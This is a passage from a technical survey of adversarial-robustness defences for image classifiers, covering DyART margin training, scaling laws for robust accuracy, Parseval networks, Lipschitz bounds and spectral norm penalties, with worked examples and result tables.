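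speed = (rate at which training raises φ at x̂) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖q

where q marks the dual norm. If an update raises the logit margin at x̂ by 0.02 and the dual norm of the slope there is 5, the boundary retreats by 0.004, or about 1/255. Unlike the gradient formula in the MMA paper, this one also covers the l-infinity norm.

The paper took a CIFAR-10 network with 75% accuracy and some robustness, ran one step of ordinary adversarial training on a batch, and computed the speed of the decision boundary relative to each correctly classified image. Among images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 29.4%, compared with 28.8% for a network with no robustness. In both cases, training on these vulnerable images made more than a quarter of them more vulnerable.

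DyART is designed to reduce this conflict by giving small margins priority. For an image with margin R, the penalty is exp(−αR)/α if R is below a threshold and zero otherwise. DyART also divides by the slope, which MMA training does not do. On the non-robust network, a DyART step reduced the margins of 15.3% of the images whose margins were below 4/255, compared with 29.2% for a step of adversarial training. These measurements cover single steps, so they do not show how often the conflicts persist over a training run.

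The exponential may contribute less than its role in the argument suggests. With the published CIFAR-10 settings of α = 3 and a threshold of 16/255, the weight on an image falls from 1 at a margin of zero to 0.83 at the threshold, so the exponential favours small margins only mildly. The threshold and the division by the slope could matter more.

The same paper trained several defences on one architecture, a 28-layer wide residual network, and attacked them all with AutoAttack:

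| Method | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

MMA training is about nine points behind ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, and it no longer has an advantage at large perturbation sizes. DyART is the most robust at 8/255, though only 0.4 points ahead of TRADES and 1.5 ahead of ordinary adversarial training. Its advantage over TRADES is clearer in accuracy on unperturbed images. With additional generated training images, DyART reached 63.89% accuracy at 8/255 and 93.69% on unperturbed images.

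The 2025 comparison by Brooks and colleagues, in which only DyART withstood AutoAttack, also includes a second DyART network selected for its accuracy on unperturbed images. It classified 84.89% of those images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.01% under AutoAttack, compared with 33.24% for the network selected for robustness. The accurate margin gradients they credited for DyART's success are therefore not enough by themselves, and the training settings matter a great deal. The comparison had no ordinary adversarial training baseline, so it cannot show whether DyART's results on that network justified its added complexity.

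### How far adversarial training has come

Direct measurements confirm that adversarial training moves the boundary away from images. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the boundary point nearest to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They then searched for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. Adversarial training increased these distances and made the boundary flatter. The training method affected both much more than the architecture did.

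In every network examined, the distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next, so an image is close to the boundary in many directions. In most cases, adversarial training also increased the number of classes found nearby. Neither result is specific to MMA training, but both help explain why an attack that follows a single direction can miss adversarial examples.

The largest gains in robust accuracy since 2020 have come from more data and larger networks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, three points above the previous record. They used the TRADES loss with a fixed ε and trained on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bunzel's 2026 comparison lists a network with 75.28%, between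 one and two points higher.

To find out how much further this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance F, which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. They then fitted the formula

loss = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + F)ᶜ/Dᵇ + E(1 + F)ᵉ

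where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but only better images reduce the third, and it does not vanish even when F is zero. With good data, the most efficient use of additional computing power is to enlarge the network and the dataset at roughly the same rate. Earlier record holders had not done this, and Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best robustness with 20% less training computation.

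The formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. People scored about the same in a small study where they classified images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the record network. About a tenth of the altered images no longer matched their original labels. Reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as the record network needed. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the networks Bartoldson and colleagues trained and assumes no improvement in architectures or training methods.

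The human study also raises a problem for margin maximisation. If a change of 8/255 can stop people recognising a horse in a picture, a margin of 8/255 around that picture is too large. Ding and colleagues had argued from the start that images differ in how much perturbation they can tolerate and that one ε for all of them is probably not ideal. The most robust networks have nevertheless been trained with a single ε.

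## Parseval networks

In *Parseval Networks* (2017), Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues at Facebook AI Research tried to stop the network from amplifying perturbations in any direction, rather than attacking it and correcting it where the attack succeeds, as adversarial training does. After every training step, they nudged the singular values of each hidden layer's weight matrix towards 1. This raised accuracy against a one-step attack by up to 11 percentage points. Later tests with stronger attacks mostly showed smaller gains, and some showed none.

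### From the Lipschitz constant to the adversarial loss

Let L be the average loss on unperturbed inputs, and L_adv the average loss when an adversary shifts each input by the worst perturbation of length at most ε. If the network's Lipschitz constant is Λ, such a shift moves the logits by at most Λε. The loss has a Lipschitz constant λ of its own, so it rises by at most λΛε. This is true of every input and therefore of the average:

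L_adv ≤ L + λΛε

For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry. The l2 norm of this vector never exceeds √2, so λ is at most √2. With Λ = 1 and ε = 36/255, an adversary can therefore add at most 0.2 to the average loss. If Λ were instead about 793,000, the product Szegedy and colleagues found for AlexNet, the limit would be about 158,000, which is too large to be useful.

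The inequality also limits the error rate. A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the clean loss is 0.15 and the adversary adds at most 0.2, the average loss on perturbed images is at most 0.35, and the network misclassifies at most about half of them.

A small Λ is not enough, because shrinking all the logits lowers Λ without moving the decision boundary. A network that gives every class the same logit has Λ = 0, but its loss L on CIFAR-10 is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Training therefore has to keep L low while the constraint limits Λ.

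Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, proved that the same limit holds for a stronger adversary, who may shift some inputs by more than ε as long as the average shift is at most ε. Xu and colleagues had considered a shared budget of this kind for the SVM. The limit is exact for the stronger adversary if the loss is convex in the input and λΛ is the loss's true Lipschitz constant. A deep network's loss is not convex in its input, so the limit may be loose.

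Cisse and colleagues also wanted to keep Λ small to limit the gap between training and test loss. A theorem by Xu and Mannor bounds this gap by a term proportional to Λ plus a term that grows with the number of balls needed to cover the input space. That number increases exponentially with the number of pixels, so for images the second term would be enormous unless the balls were very large. The theorem therefore motivates the method but doesn't provide a useful numerical bound.

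### Orthonormal rows

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so Cisse and colleagues aimed for a constant of at most 1 in every hidden layer. For a layer with no more outputs than inputs, they required the rows of W to be orthonormal, meaning that each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others:

WWᵀ = I

All singular values of a matrix with orthonormal rows equal 1. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1) preserves the length of any vector in the plane of its two rows and maps the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6, 0), to zero. Such a matrix can discard part of a perturbation but never enlarge it. In signal processing, its columns are said to form a Parseval tight frame, which gave the networks their name.

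A layer whose rows all have length 1 can still have a large spectral norm if the rows point in similar directions. With 2,048 identical rows of length 1, the norm is √2048, or about 45, because a perturbation along the common direction changes every output. For this reason Cisse and colleagues distinguished their method from weight normalisation, an earlier technique that controls only the lengths of the rows.

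Orthonormality is also stricter than robustness requires, because it sets every singular value to 1, while the inequality above needs only the largest to be at most 1. Cisse and colleagues chose it because they considered computing the largest singular value during training impractical. Power iteration, which the next section covers, estimates that value with little computation.

### Convolutions

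A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, its kernel, to every patch of the image. Cisse and colleagues wrote this as two operations. The first copies the patches into the columns of a large matrix, and the second multiplies that matrix by W, the kernel reshaped into a matrix. The copying amplifies perturbations even if W does not, because each pixel appears in several overlapping patches.

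In one dimension, with patches of width 2k + 1, each input value appears in at most 2k + 1 patches. Copying can therefore multiply the squared length of a perturbation by up to 2k + 1, and its length by up to √(2k + 1). Parseval networks keep the rows of W orthonormal and divide the layer's output by √(2k + 1). For a 3 by 3 kernel on an image, each value is copied up to nine times, so the divisor is 3.

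The divisor is correct for the worst kernel and too large for others. With a single channel, a kernel whose nine weights all equal 1/3 has length 1 as a row. Away from the edges, it turns a uniform image of brightness c into one of brightness 3c, so dividing by 3 brings the layer's norm to about 1. A kernel with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere copies the image unchanged, so the layer's norm is already 1 and the division reduces it to 1/3. Ten such layers in sequence would shrink the signal by a factor of about 59,000.

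*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) obtained much tighter bounds on convolutional layers, partly by counting more carefully how often each pixel is used. For instance, if the kernel moves two pixels at a time, each pixel appears in at most four 3 by 3 patches, so a divisor of 2 is enough.

### Averages in residual layers

A residual network adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, giving x + f(x). If f has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, because x and f(x) may change in the same direction. The 28-layer residual networks in the experiments contain 12 such blocks, so these sums alone could amplify a perturbation by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096.

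Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average:

α₁x + α₂f(x), where α₁ and α₂ are not negative and α₁ + α₂ = 1

If x and f(x) each move by at most some distance, their weighted average moves by no more than that distance, so the Lipschitz constant stays at 1. The network learns the two coefficients, which must be nonnegative and sum to 1. A gradient step can break these conditions, so the algorithm then moves the coefficients to the nearest permitted pair. For example, it changes (0.9, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2) by subtracting 0.1 from each. An equal subtraction from (1.3, −0.1) would leave a negative coefficient, so the algorithm moves that pair to (1, 0), the nearest permitted one.

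### The update and its effect on a singular value

To keep the rows orthonormal, Cisse and colleagues started from a penalty on each weight matrix:

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

For a matrix with fewer rows than columns, WᵀW cannot equal the identity. But the penalty differs from the same expression with WWᵀ only by a constant, so both have the same gradient and the same minimisers. Minimising the penalty fully after every training step would be slow and could undo much of what the step had learned. The algorithm therefore takes a single gradient step on it. The printed gradient is β(WWᵀ − I)W, and subtracting this from W gives the update

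W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The true gradient is twice the printed one, but the missing factor of two only changes which value of β corresponds to a given penalty strength.

The singular value decomposition makes the effect of the update easy to follow. Write W as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal and contains the singular values. Then WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ, so the update leaves U and V alone and changes each singular value separately:

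σ → (1 + β)σ − βσ³

A singular value of 1 stays at 1, larger values shrink and smaller ones grow. With β = 0.5, a value of 1.2 becomes 1.8 − 0.864 = 0.936 after one step, about 0.994 after two and 0.99995 after three.

The experiments used much smaller values of β, 0.0003 for CIFAR and 0.0001 for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. With β = 0.0003, a singular value of 1.2 falls only to 1.19984 after one step and is still about 1.10 after 1,000 steps. When a singular value is close to 1, each step multiplies its distance from 1 by 1 − 2β, or 0.9994. Halving that distance takes about 1,155 steps, roughly three passes through the CIFAR training set in batches of 128. With β = 0.0001, halving it takes about 3,500 steps.

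Training on CIFAR lasted 200 epochs, or about 78,000 steps, which would be ample time for the Parseval update to bring the singular values close to 1 if nothing opposed it. But each step on the classification loss also changes them. If those steps keep raising one singular value by 0.0001 each, it settles at about 1.14, where the two effects cancel. Over 28 consecutive layers, a factor of 1.14 per layer could amplify a perturbation about 39 times.

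For large fully connected layers, Cisse and colleagues saved computation by applying the update to a random 30% of the rows. The computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so this cuts it to about 9%. Any given pair of rows is therefore updated together in only about one update in eleven. For convolutional layers, whose matrices are small, the full update adds little computation to training.

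### An old algorithm, cut short

Björck and Bowie published an iterative method in 1971 for finding the orthonormal matrix closest to a given one. As Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, pointed out, the Parseval update is a special case of it. The simplest version of the method repeats

A ← A(I + ½(I − AᵀA))

Multiplying this out gives 1.5A − 0.5AAᵀA, which is the Parseval update with β = 0.5. At that value the factor 1 − 2β is zero, so near the solution each step roughly squares the error instead of reducing it by a fixed proportion. Brau and colleagues describe the penalty with this step size as the projection algorithm stopped after a few steps.

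The iteration diverges if the starting matrix is too large. With β = 0.5, any singular value above √5 (about 2.24) grows in size at every step. Brau and colleagues recommend first rescaling the matrix to a spectral norm of at most 1. Anil and colleagues found that about 15 iterations usually give a close approximation. Parseval training performs one iteration per batch, with a β more than a thousand times smaller.

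The Parseval property is not hard to reach when it is the only objective. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) optimised randomly initialised convolutional layers for it, including layers that skip pixels, and reached it to within about one part in ten million. Training a Parseval network also minimises the classification loss, which pulls the weights away from this property.

### Why the method gives no certificate

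Cisse and colleagues plotted the singular values of two layers of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. The values clustered tightly around 1 with Parseval training and were widely spread with plain gradient descent. With weight decay, which penalises squared weights, many were close to zero. The constraint therefore worked well on average, but a certificate depends on the largest singular value of every layer, which the paper does not report.

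Cisse and colleagues also exempted the last layer from the Parseval constraint and regularised it with ordinary weight decay, so the network's Lipschitz constant can be as large as that layer's norm even if every hidden layer satisfies the constraint exactly. This is reasonable for a classifier trained with cross-entropy, which needs large logits to reach a low loss, but it means nobody knows Λ in advance.

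One can measure the layers' norms after training and multiply them. Tsuzuku and colleagues computed certificates for several networks trained on SVHN. For the Parseval network, they could not certify an l2 radius of even 0.029, about a fifth of 36/255, for half of the test images.

### Results against a one-step attack

The main experiments used wide residual networks, which have fewer layers than ordinary residual networks but more channels in each. The CIFAR networks had 28 layers and the SVHN network 16. The comparison networks used weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. All the attacks used FGSM.

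Cisse and colleagues stated the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio:

20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

At a ratio of 40, the perturbation's norm is 1% of the image's; at 33, it is 2.2%. According to *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), which adopted the same scale, a ratio of about 33 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an l-infinity size of 0.01, or 2.5/255. Even the largest perturbations in the table are therefore less than a third of the later standard limit of 8/255.

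| Dataset and method | No attack | Ratio 50 | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 95.63% | 90.16% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| CIFAR-10, orthonormal rows only | 95.82% | 91.85% | 78.79% | 61.38% |
| CIFAR-10, full Parseval | 96.28% | 93.03% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 95.49% | 91.17% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial and Parseval | 96.08% | 92.51% | 86.89% | 84.53% |
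| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 79.70% | 65.76% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| CIFAR-100, orthonormal rows only | 81.07% | 70.33% | 49.97% | 32.99% |
| CIFAR-100, full Parseval | 80.72% | 72.43% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 79.23% | 67.06% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial and Parseval | 80.19% | 73.41% | 58.86% | 39.56% |
| SVHN, ordinary training | 98.38% | 97.04% | 92.71% | 88.11% |
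| SVHN, full Parseval | 98.13% | 97.86% | 93.55% | 88.47% |

At a ratio of 40, the full method gained 5.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on CIFAR-100. At 33, its gain on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.9 points, while adversarial training alone gained 17.7. The comparison probably favours adversarial training, because it used the same one-step attack in training as in the test. For the smallest perturbations, however, Parseval networks did better than adversarially trained ones on both CIFAR datasets.

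Cisse and colleagues concluded that the constraint protects the immediate neighbourhood of each image, so adversarial training helps mainly against larger perturbations. They recommended combining the two when perturbations are large. On CIFAR-10, the combination was about as good as adversarial training alone. But on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 33, it scored 12.2 points lower than adversarial training alone, and also lower than the Parseval network without adversarial training. Cisse and colleagues do not explain this result.

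At a ratio of 33, networks with orthonormal rows but no weighted averages did worse than undefended networks, by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. The averages therefore seem to matter at least as much as the constraint on the weights. The full method never gained more than about one point on SVHN, where the undefended network was already fairly robust to these perturbations. The table does not report variation between runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

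Fully connected networks with four hidden layers were consistently more robust with Parseval training than with weight decay on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Parseval training matched adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and combining the two worked best on MNIST.

### Clean accuracy, speed and use of capacity

Parseval training raised accuracy on unperturbed images by 0.65 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, whereas most defences reduce it. A 40-layer Parseval network reached 81.76% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.12% for the best ordinary wide residual network at the time. On SVHN, the Parseval network was 0.25 points worse than the ordinary one in Cisse and colleagues' table, although they wrote that their networks did better on unperturbed images in all the datasets.

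Others have partly confirmed the gain. Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018), in *Laplacian Networks*, trained ten 18-layer residual networks per method on CIFAR-10 and also found that Parseval training improved clean accuracy. Yan and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by 0.7 points on one small CIFAR-10 network but lowered it by 1.4 points on another.

Parseval networks also learned in fewer epochs than ordinary ones. Cisse and colleagues suggested that orthonormal weights keep the optimisation problem well conditioned, meaning that no direction in a layer is much steeper or flatter than the others. They did not test this explanation separately. The comparison networks used dropout, which can slow learning, and it is unclear from the paper whether the Parseval networks used it too.

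Parseval training also changes what the layers compute. For each layer of the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, Cisse and colleagues counted the dimensions needed to account for 99% of the variation in its outputs. In the fourth hidden layer, this was 0.5% of the available dimensions with weight decay, 0.4% with adversarial training added, and 56% with Parseval training. Adversarial training and Parseval training both made this network more robust, but evidently in different ways, since only Parseval training spread the variation over many dimensions.

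### Tests with iterative attacks

The original experiments used only single-step attacks. Tsuzuku and colleagues tested Parseval networks on SVHN with the same architecture, a 16-layer wide residual network, against 100 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack. This attack runs gradient descent on a loss built from logit differences to find a short l2 perturbation.

| l2 size of the perturbation | Weight decay | Parseval |
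|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.31% | 98.30% |
| 0.2 | 72.38% | 71.35% |
| 0.5 | 20.98% | 17.92% |
| 1.0 | 2.02% | 0.94% |

The Parseval network was slightly less robust at every size. This is the most direct evidence against the method, because the attack uses the norm that the constraint controls. However, it covers only one dataset, the one on which Parseval training had gained least in 2017.

Yan and colleagues compared Parseval training with their own method, *Deep Defense*, on four small networks. In the table below, results for ordinary training are on the left of each arrow and results for Parseval training are on the right. The last two columns give the average l2 length of the perturbations the attacks needed.

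| Network | Accuracy under PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.19% → 1.18% | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.84 → 0.83 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 26.17% → 23.06% | 1.48 → 1.50 | 1.40 → 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10, first convolutional network | 21.34% → 27.91% | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, second convolutional network | 34.41% → 36.59% | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.41 → 0.41 |

Only the first CIFAR-10 network improved clearly under all three attacks. Yan and colleagues also ran FGSM at several perturbation sizes and found the same pattern as in the original table. At moderate sizes, Parseval training helped two of the networks by more than 12 points. At the largest size, all four networks did worse with Parseval training than with ordinary training, some only slightly, and the second CIFAR-10 network fell from 33.56% to 17.74%.

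These tests may understate how effective the constraint can be. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks rather than training them from scratch, with β = 0.0001 on MNIST and 0.0003 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST runs lasted about five epochs. If the batch size was 100, that would be 3,000 steps, too few to halve even a small deviation from orthonormality.

Lassance and colleagues used β = 0.01, which halves a small deviation in about 34 steps. They applied the update to all the rows and fixed the weights in the residual layers at one half each. Under both FGSM and DeepFool, the most robust networks combined Parseval training with their own method, which limits how fast the distances between classes change from layer to layer. *Graphs for deep learning representations* added a 20-step PGD attack of size 0.01 and a test with perturbations made for another network. Parseval training also helped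 against the perturbations made for another network, which suggests its benefit did not come only from hiding useful gradients from the attacker. A stronger constraint may therefore work better than the one in the original paper, but no experiment has varied β under a strong attack while holding everything else fixed.

Cranko and colleagues used β = 0.5 and 100 steps of PGD, in both the l2 and l-infinity norms. Their networks were fully connected, and for CIFAR-10 the attack changed 512 features computed by another network instead of the image. A Gaussian kernel classifier with a limit on its Lipschitz constant was more robust than the Parseval networks on all three datasets. The experiment did not include an unconstrained network, so it does not show whether the Parseval constraint helped.

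None of these studies used AutoAttack, and there appears to be no published AutoAttack result for an image classifier trained with the original method. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) still lists Parseval networks among the defences for image classification.

### Why the gains are small

Batch normalisation is one likely reason. It divides each channel by its standard deviation σ and multiplies it by a learned factor γ, so at test time it is a linear layer whose Lipschitz constant is the largest |γ|/σ of any channel. If the Parseval constraint makes a layer's output three times smaller, σ shrinks equally and the normalised output is unchanged. Tsuzuku and colleagues argued that this cancels the constraint in networks like theirs. *Parseval Networks* reports using batch normalisation in its ordinary networks but does not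 make clear whether the Parseval ones had it, and its analysis leaves it out.

The other reason Tsuzuku and colleagues gave is that Parseval training does nothing to enlarge the logit margin. An image is safe if its logit margin is large compared with the Lipschitz constant, and the Parseval constraint affects only the latter. Cross-entropy rewards larger logits, but the network can produce them by scaling up its unconstrained last layer, which does not move the decision boundary.

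The original tests also used a different norm from the constraint, since orthonormal rows limit the effect of l2 perturbations and FGSM is an l-infinity attack. As with the SVM, an l2 constraint gives only weak protection against such attacks when the input has thousands of dimensions. However, FGSM is not the most damaging perturbation of its l2 length. If the entries of the gradient are normally distributed around zero, FGSM increases the linearised loss by only about 80% as much as a step of equal l2 length along the gradient. Cisse and colleagues described an l-infinity version of the constraint, which rescales each row so that the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 1, but did not test it.

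In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Liang and Huang concluded from the original results that Parseval training improves robustness only slightly in most cases and reduces it in some. That is fair for SVHN and for the larger perturbations on CIFAR-10, but less so for the 10.8-point gain on CIFAR-100. They also questioned the reasoning behind the constraint, which assumes that large layer norms produce a large Lipschitz constant and that this makes the network easy to fool.

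Neither step is necessary. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 1,000 and applies ReLU, and the next multiplies the result by −1,000 and applies ReLU again. Both norms are 1,000, but the output is always zero, so the Lipschitz constant of the pair is zero. Liang and Huang also proved that if the classes are far enough apart, networks with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants can classify every perturbed input correctly. Such a network can be steep between the classes, where there are no data, and flat around the inputs.

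These arguments show that robustness does not require small norms, but small norms can still help, because a network with a small Lipschitz constant and large logit margins is certainly robust. Parseval training controls the Lipschitz constant only approximately and is not designed to increase the margins.

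## Spectral norm penalties in ordinary and adversarial training

Parseval training pushes every singular value of a layer towards 1, although only the largest limits how far the layer can amplify a perturbation. A looser approach restrains only the largest. Researchers first used it mainly to improve accuracy on new data and to stabilise image generators. Later experiments added it to adversarial training, where it raised accuracy on attacked test images. Critics object that shrinking the weights shrinks the margins equally. This holds when all the weights shrink by the same factor, but a penalty applied during training usually changes more than their scale.

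### Power iteration

These methods need each layer's largest singular value at every training step. Computing it exactly takes too long for large layers, so they estimate it by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the layer's weight matrix W, then by its transpose Wᵀ, and rescales the result to length 1 each time. Every round increases the vector's component along the direction that W amplifies most.

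In this example, the matrix has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and singular values √45 ≈ 6.708 and √5 ≈ 2.236, and the starting vector is u = (1, 0).

1. Wu is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8).
2. Wᵀv is (5, 4), which has length 6.403. This is the first estimate of the spectral norm. Dividing by it gives the new u, (0.781, 0.625).
3. The second round gives v = (0.351, 0.936) and Wᵀv = (4.80, 4.68), so the estimate rises to 6.704.
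4. The third round gives 6.708, which is correct to three decimals.

The direction that W amplifies most is (1, 1). The starting vector had equal parts along (1, 1) and the perpendicular direction (1, −1). Each round multiplies the size of the (1, −1) part relative to the (1, 1) part by the squared ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger, here 5/45, or one ninth.

The estimate approaches the true norm from below, which can make certificates unsound, as the next section explains. For training, one round per step is usually enough, because the weights change little between steps and the algorithm can start from the previous step's u.

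### Penalty, normalisation and projection

Yoshida and Miyato proposed a penalty on spectral norms in 2017. In the form that Bietti, Chen and Mairal (2019), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, use, training minimises

average loss + λ · Σ over layers of ‖W‖₂²

where ‖W‖₂ is a layer's spectral norm. The gradient of ‖W‖₂ with respect to W is the matrix vuᵀ, built from the two vectors that power iteration has already found. A small step against this gradient lowers the largest singular value and leaves the others alone.

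Miyato and colleagues introduced spectral normalisation in 2018 for generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second cannot tell from real ones. The network computes with W/‖W‖₂ instead of W, so the norm always has the same value. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, loosened this to

W / max(1, ‖W‖₂/β)

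which rescales a layer only if its norm exceeds the cap β. They found that this made training faster.

Gouk and colleagues' projection, also from 2018, uses the same kind of rescaling but applies it to the stored weights after each ordinary training step, whereas normalisation makes the division part of the network, so it affects the gradient. Bietti and colleagues tried another projection, which lowers every singular value above a limit to that limit. Training then hardly reduced the loss, so they started with a loose limit and tightened it over the first few epochs.

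The example matrix shows how these methods differ. The two shrinking steps in the table both reduce the largest singular value by 10%.

| Method | Largest singular value | Smallest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | 6.71 | 2.24 |
| One step on the spectral penalty | 6.04 | 2.24 |
| One step of weight decay | 6.04 | 2.01 |
| Rescaling to a norm of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cutting singular values down to 3 | 3 | 2.24 |
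| Parseval updates until they converge | 1 | 1 |

### The norm of a convolution

Miyato and colleagues normalised each convolutional layer by the spectral norm of its reshaped kernel, a small matrix with one row per output channel. This norm is easy to compute but does not account for the overlap between patches, so it is not the spectral norm of the layer.

In one dimension, the kernels (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have norm 1 when treated as one-row matrices. The first copies its input, so the layer's norm is also 1. The second turns a constant signal of 1s into a constant signal of 1.4s, so the layer's norm is 1.4. With 3 by 3 kernels, the layer's norm can be up to 3 times the matrix's norm, so the product of the norms over five layers can be underestimated by a factor of up to 243.

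Sedghi, Gupta and Long showed in 2018 how to compute all the singular values of a convolutional layer exactly with a Fourier transform, provided that the kernel moves one pixel at a time and wraps around at the edges of the image. Such a layer acts on each frequency separately. With one channel, it multiplies each frequency by a fixed number, and the absolute values of these numbers are the singular values. For the kernel (0.6, 0.8) and a signal of four values, the singular values are 1.4, 1, 1 and 0.2.

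With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix instead of a single number, and the layer's norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. For 64 channels and a 32 by 32 image, this replaces one 65,536 by 65,536 matrix with 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64.

Farnia and colleagues ran power iteration on the convolutional layer itself so that their method would work with any stride and padding. The convolution replaces multiplication by W, and the transposed convolution, a standard operation in deep learning software, replaces multiplication by Wᵀ. In their comparison, normalising by the reshaped kernel did not control the layer's true norm and gave worse results on new data.

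### Margins divided by spectral norms

One theoretical argument for these methods concerns accuracy on new data. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, with high probability over the choice of training set, a network's test error is at most

(share of training images with a logit margin below γ) + (a term that grows with B·R / (γ√n))

Here B is the largest l2 norm of an image, n is the number of training images and R is the product of the layers' spectral norms times a correction factor. The bound omits logarithmic factors and constants. The ratio γ/R is a normalised margin, so rescaling the weights does not change the bound.

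Farnia and colleagues use a later version of the bound, which also grows with the network's depth and width. Its correction factor is the square root of

Σ over layers of ‖W‖_F² / ‖W‖₂²

where ‖W‖_F² is the sum of the squared singular values. Each ratio lies between 1 and the number of singular values. It reaches this maximum when they are all equal, as in a Parseval layer. Lowering only the largest singular value therefore reduces the product of the norms but raises the correction factor somewhat.

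The bound is too loose to predict an error rate. Suppose that a network has five layers of 500 units, that each layer has spectral norm 1 and a ratio of 10, and that there are 50,000 training images of norm 49. If the unstated constant is 1, the second term is about 480/γ. The logit margin γ cannot exceed 69 in this network, so the term is at least about 700%, while an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The bound is more useful for comparing networks.

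Farnia and colleagues extended the bound to test error under particular attacks. For a one-step l2 attack of size ε, the product of the spectral norms acquires an extra factor:

1 + (ε/κ) · P · (s₁ + s₁s₂ + … + s₁s₂⋯s_L)

where s₁ to s_L are the layers' spectral norms, P is their product, and κ is a lower limit on the size of the loss gradient near the data. For five layers of norm 1, the factor is 1 + 5ε/κ. If every norm is 2, it is 1 + 1,984ε/κ. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and does not cover stronger attacks than the one it names.

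### The link to the support vector machine

Bietti and colleagues connect the same penalties to the SVM. A kernel SVM with weights w scores an input by w·Φ(x), and its regulariser is ½‖w‖². They treat a deep network f in the same way, as a linear function of Φ(x) for a suitable kernel, and write ‖f‖ for the length of its weight vector in feature space. For their kernel, Φ never increases the distance between two inputs, so

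|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖x − x′‖₂

The norm that an SVM penalises is therefore also an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A feature-space margin of m guarantees an input margin of at least m, without the conversion that a Gaussian kernel needs. The construction assumes a network that has no biases and uses a smooth approximation of ReLU. Bietti and colleagues hope that penalties derived from it also suit ordinary ReLU networks, but they do not prove this.

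‖f‖ cannot be computed for a deep network, but it has usable upper and lower bounds. One upper bound increases with every layer's spectral norm, so spectral penalties reduce it. Two lower bounds are the largest change in output that a perturbation of length 1 can cause and the largest gradient of the output with respect to the input. Attacks search for perturbations that cause large changes in output, while gradient penalties reduce the gradient.

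Xu and colleagues proved that norm penalties and adversarial training are equivalent, but their result requires data that the classifier cannot separate, and deep networks usually fit their training data. Adversarial training barely penalises ‖f‖ at images that are already safe, so it may stabilise the network near the training data while ‖f‖ grows. Spectral penalties act everywhere, but through a bound on ‖f‖ that may be far from its true value.

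In their experiments, Bietti and colleagues found spectral penalties useful for limiting a model's complexity but less effective for robustness than methods based on the lower bounds. Combining the two overcame this weakness, perhaps because it gave better control near the data.

### Spectral normalisation during adversarial training

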